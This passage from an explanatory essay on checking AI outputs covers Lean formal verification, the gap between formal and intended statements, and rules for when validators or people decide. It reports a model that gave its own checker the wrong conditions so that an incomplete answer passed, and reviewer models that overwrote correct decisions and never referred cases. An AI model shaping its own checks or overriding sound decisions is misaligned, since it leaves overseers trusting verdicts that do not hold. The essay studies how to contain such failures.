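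Some mathematicians want more than a machine-checked proof. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Benjamin Friedman says he believes results that Lean has checked, but he calls this basically an appeal to authority and doesn't claim to know that such a result is true until he has studied the proof himself. That is a reasonable standard for understanding mathematics. But the argument about the chain of checkers concerns when to act on a verdict, and for that a developer needs only a low enough risk of error.

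### Does the formal statement match what people meant?

An exact checker establishes only that a proof fits the statement it was given, so someone still has to check that the statement is the right one.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example with Fermat's Last Theorem, which rules out positive whole-number solutions to *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. A short Lean version looks right but is false, because it allows *a*, *b* and *c* to be zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement but would reject any proof of it. A mistake that made the formal statement easier to prove than the real theorem would be harder to notice, because Lean would accept a valid proof of that statement.

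AI-written mathematics made this a practical problem in late 2026. In October OpenAI released 722 papers, about 45 percent of them with Lean code. Xena looked at 290 theorems that came with code and found that for about 38 of them, or 13 percent, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One paper sets out to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra posed in 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. A reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily assume the check covered the whole result.

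DeMillo and Lipton treat OpenAI's withdrawal of some manuscripts as evidence that automated proof is unreliable. But Xena notes that the three withdrawn papers, which had a sign error, came without Lean code. The episode therefore supports exact checking more than it undermines it.

Reading a formal statement can take a lot of work. In the autumn the company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions in an AI-generated library. Xena reports no known careful check of the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the classification. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof works, since a badly wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false and therefore unprovable.

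The written argument and the Lean proof can also differ. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) examines OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up. It argues that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. If the formal statement is right, the Lean proof still establishes the theorem, but it isn't evidence that the written argument is correct.

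Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can resolve every ambiguity in written mathematics. They show that this task is harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve in general. Their result covers all possible texts, so an expert may still be able to settle what one particular statement means. Xena finds that this is usually easy for a mathematician who knows Lean, as long as the definitions aren't too long.

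A developer can at least prevent the generator from choosing the statement it has to prove. Lean's Comparator tool takes a statement from one file, a proof from another, and a list of the assumptions the proof may use. A person can write and check the first file before a model produces the second.

An experiment by Yin shows the danger of skipping this step. A language model broke mathematics problems into parts and stated the conditions that an exact checker should test. The checker passed all 42 of its own tests. But on 20 problems, the whole system solved 16, 15 and 13 in three runs, while the same model without the checker solved all 20 every time. The model had often given the checker the wrong thing to check. On one problem, the full answer was 0 and 2, but the system proposed only 2. The checker substituted 2 into the equation, found that it worked, and passed the incomplete answer.

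Even careful people can leave a definition too loose. DeMillo and Lipton recall Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, which says that the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces equals 2. It holds for a cube (8 − 12 + 6), but not for a solid shaped like a picture frame. Euler had in mind solids without holes, and mathematicians took about another hundred years to work out a definition that excluded solids with holes. The retailer's policy on opened headphones had the same flaw, because its author hadn't thought of faulty ones.

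Exact checking therefore requires somebody to express the requirement in a form that a program can test, which is impossible for a question such as whether a reply is polite. Somebody also has to confirm that the formal version matches what people wanted. A person usually does this second job, though it may be much less work than checking the output itself. A mathematician can read a one-page statement even if its proof, like the one Anthropic produced for Fermat's Last Theorem, is 13 million lines long.

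### Cases for a person to decide

When no exact checker exists, a developer can send some cases to people, but the hard part is choosing which ones. *Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026) proposes choosing them by disagreement between models. Several models score an answer against legal requirements such as data protection, and if their scores differ by more than a set amount, a person decides.

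Dussert tested four small models on 49 labelled cases, and they agreed with the labels between 51.5 and 69.1 percent of the time. No model was best on every requirement. Dussert has not yet tested whether the cases on which models disagree are the ones that most need human review. Any mistake that all the models share would go unreviewed, because it would produce no disagreement.

Samani and Atkeson describe a more careful rule, from a robot planner called KnowNo. The planner's language model scores several possible actions. The developer uses examples with known answers to set a threshold so that the actions above it include the right one with a chosen probability, say 95 percent. If only one action is above the threshold, the robot carries it out; otherwise it asks the user. The guarantee holds for new requests that resemble the examples.

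The retailer could apply the same rule to "pass" and "reject", and call an employee whenever both verdicts score above the threshold. It would have to set the threshold on wrong drafts separately, since always choosing "pass" would be right for 95 percent of drafts.

Cases that the validator passes with confidence also need some checking. Samani and Atkeson point out that a system learns only from the outputs it checks, so it won't detect a decline in a model it has stopped checking. The retailer's random sample of accepted drafts provides this check.

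People at the end of the chain can be wrong too, as the testers who approved most of the dangerous commands were. But a person's decision does settle some questions. The retailer decides whether a customer must pay a restocking fee on faulty headphones, so no further checker could show that the retailer was mistaken about its own policy. Yin distinguishes between a record that someone authorised an action and evidence that a claim is true. A manager's approval establishes that the retailer agreed to a refund, but not that the headphones were faulty.

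A developer who has people review doubtful cases and a sample of the rest is in effect rejecting the first premise. The developer acts on the validator's verdicts before fully checking the validator, and keeps checking it while it is in use. This takes staff time, and some wrong outputs go out before anyone finds them.

### How much power should a validator have?

A developer can also reduce the harm from a wrong verdict by restricting what the validator may do. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (Ali, 2026) compares two rules for a model that reviews another model's decision. Under broad override, the reviewer's recommendation replaces the original decision. Under what Ali calls an evidence gate, the recommendation replaces the decision only if the reviewer shows that the decision breaks a stated rule and that the recommendation obeys it. An ordinary program checks this evidence against the data.

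In one set of 96 tasks, a model was given seven policies and had to choose, from those that protected one member of a group, the one that best suited everyone. In another 96 tasks, the choice was between public projects, within limits such as a budget. Two fairly small models, Qwen3 8B and Mistral Small 24B, reviewed decisions that Ali had prepared in advance. Some decisions were the best choice, some broke the task's requirements, and some met the requirements but weren't the best choice. Ali applied both rules about the reviewer's authority to the same reviews, so any difference came from that authority and not from the reviewer's judgment.

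| Task and reviewer | Correct decisions spoiled by broad override (of 96) | Permitted but inferior decisions corrected only by broad override (of 96) |
|---|---|---|
| Policies, Qwen | 85 | 2 |
| Policies, Mistral | 85 | 6 |
| Projects, Qwen | 57 | 49 |
| Projects, Mistral | 39 | 84 |

The evidence gate spoiled none of the correct decisions, as its design guarantees. It repaired only two fewer rule-breaking decisions than broad override did, both in Qwen's reviews of projects. But it couldn't improve a decision that was merely second best, which was a serious drawback on the project tasks.

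The better rule therefore depends on how often the generator is right, because a reviewer that can change anything can do more harm when the generator is good. Among project decisions that obeyed the limits, the gate gave better results overall only if more than 46 percent were already the best choice with Qwen as reviewer, or more than 68 percent with Mistral. For the policy tasks, the thresholds were about 2 percent with Qwen and 7 percent with Mistral.

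Ali then told the reviewers they could keep the decision, replace it or refer it to someone else. Qwen kept all 48 correct decisions, but also 19 of 48 that broke the rule. Mistral replaced all 48 correct decisions with worse ones. Neither model referred any cases in 288 reviews. A developer therefore can't assume that a validator will refer cases just because its instructions allow it, and may need separate software to decide when a person should step in.

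These were small models choosing from tables where a program could compute the right answer, and the decisions they reviewed had no real consequences. Stronger reviewers would probably change fewer correct decisions to wrong ones. The gate also enforces only the rule its designer wrote down, so an incomplete rule would leave the same gap as an incomplete formal statement.

The retailer could go further than Ali's gate and let its validator block a draft but never rewrite it. Of every 1,000 drafts, the validator rejects 40 wrong ones and 95 correct ones. If it could rewrite the drafts it rejected, it might introduce errors into the 95 correct ones while trying to repair the 40 wrong ones. A validator that can only block can't introduce new errors itself, but an employee has to read all 135 rejected drafts or the generator has to try again, which delays the 95 correct replies.

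Blocking doesn't stop the 10 wrong drafts that the validator passes. For those, the retailer needs an exact check on the refund amount or a limit on what any reply can commit it to. For example, the payment system could reject any refund above €108 for the headphones unless an employee approves it, even if the validator passed a reply promising more.
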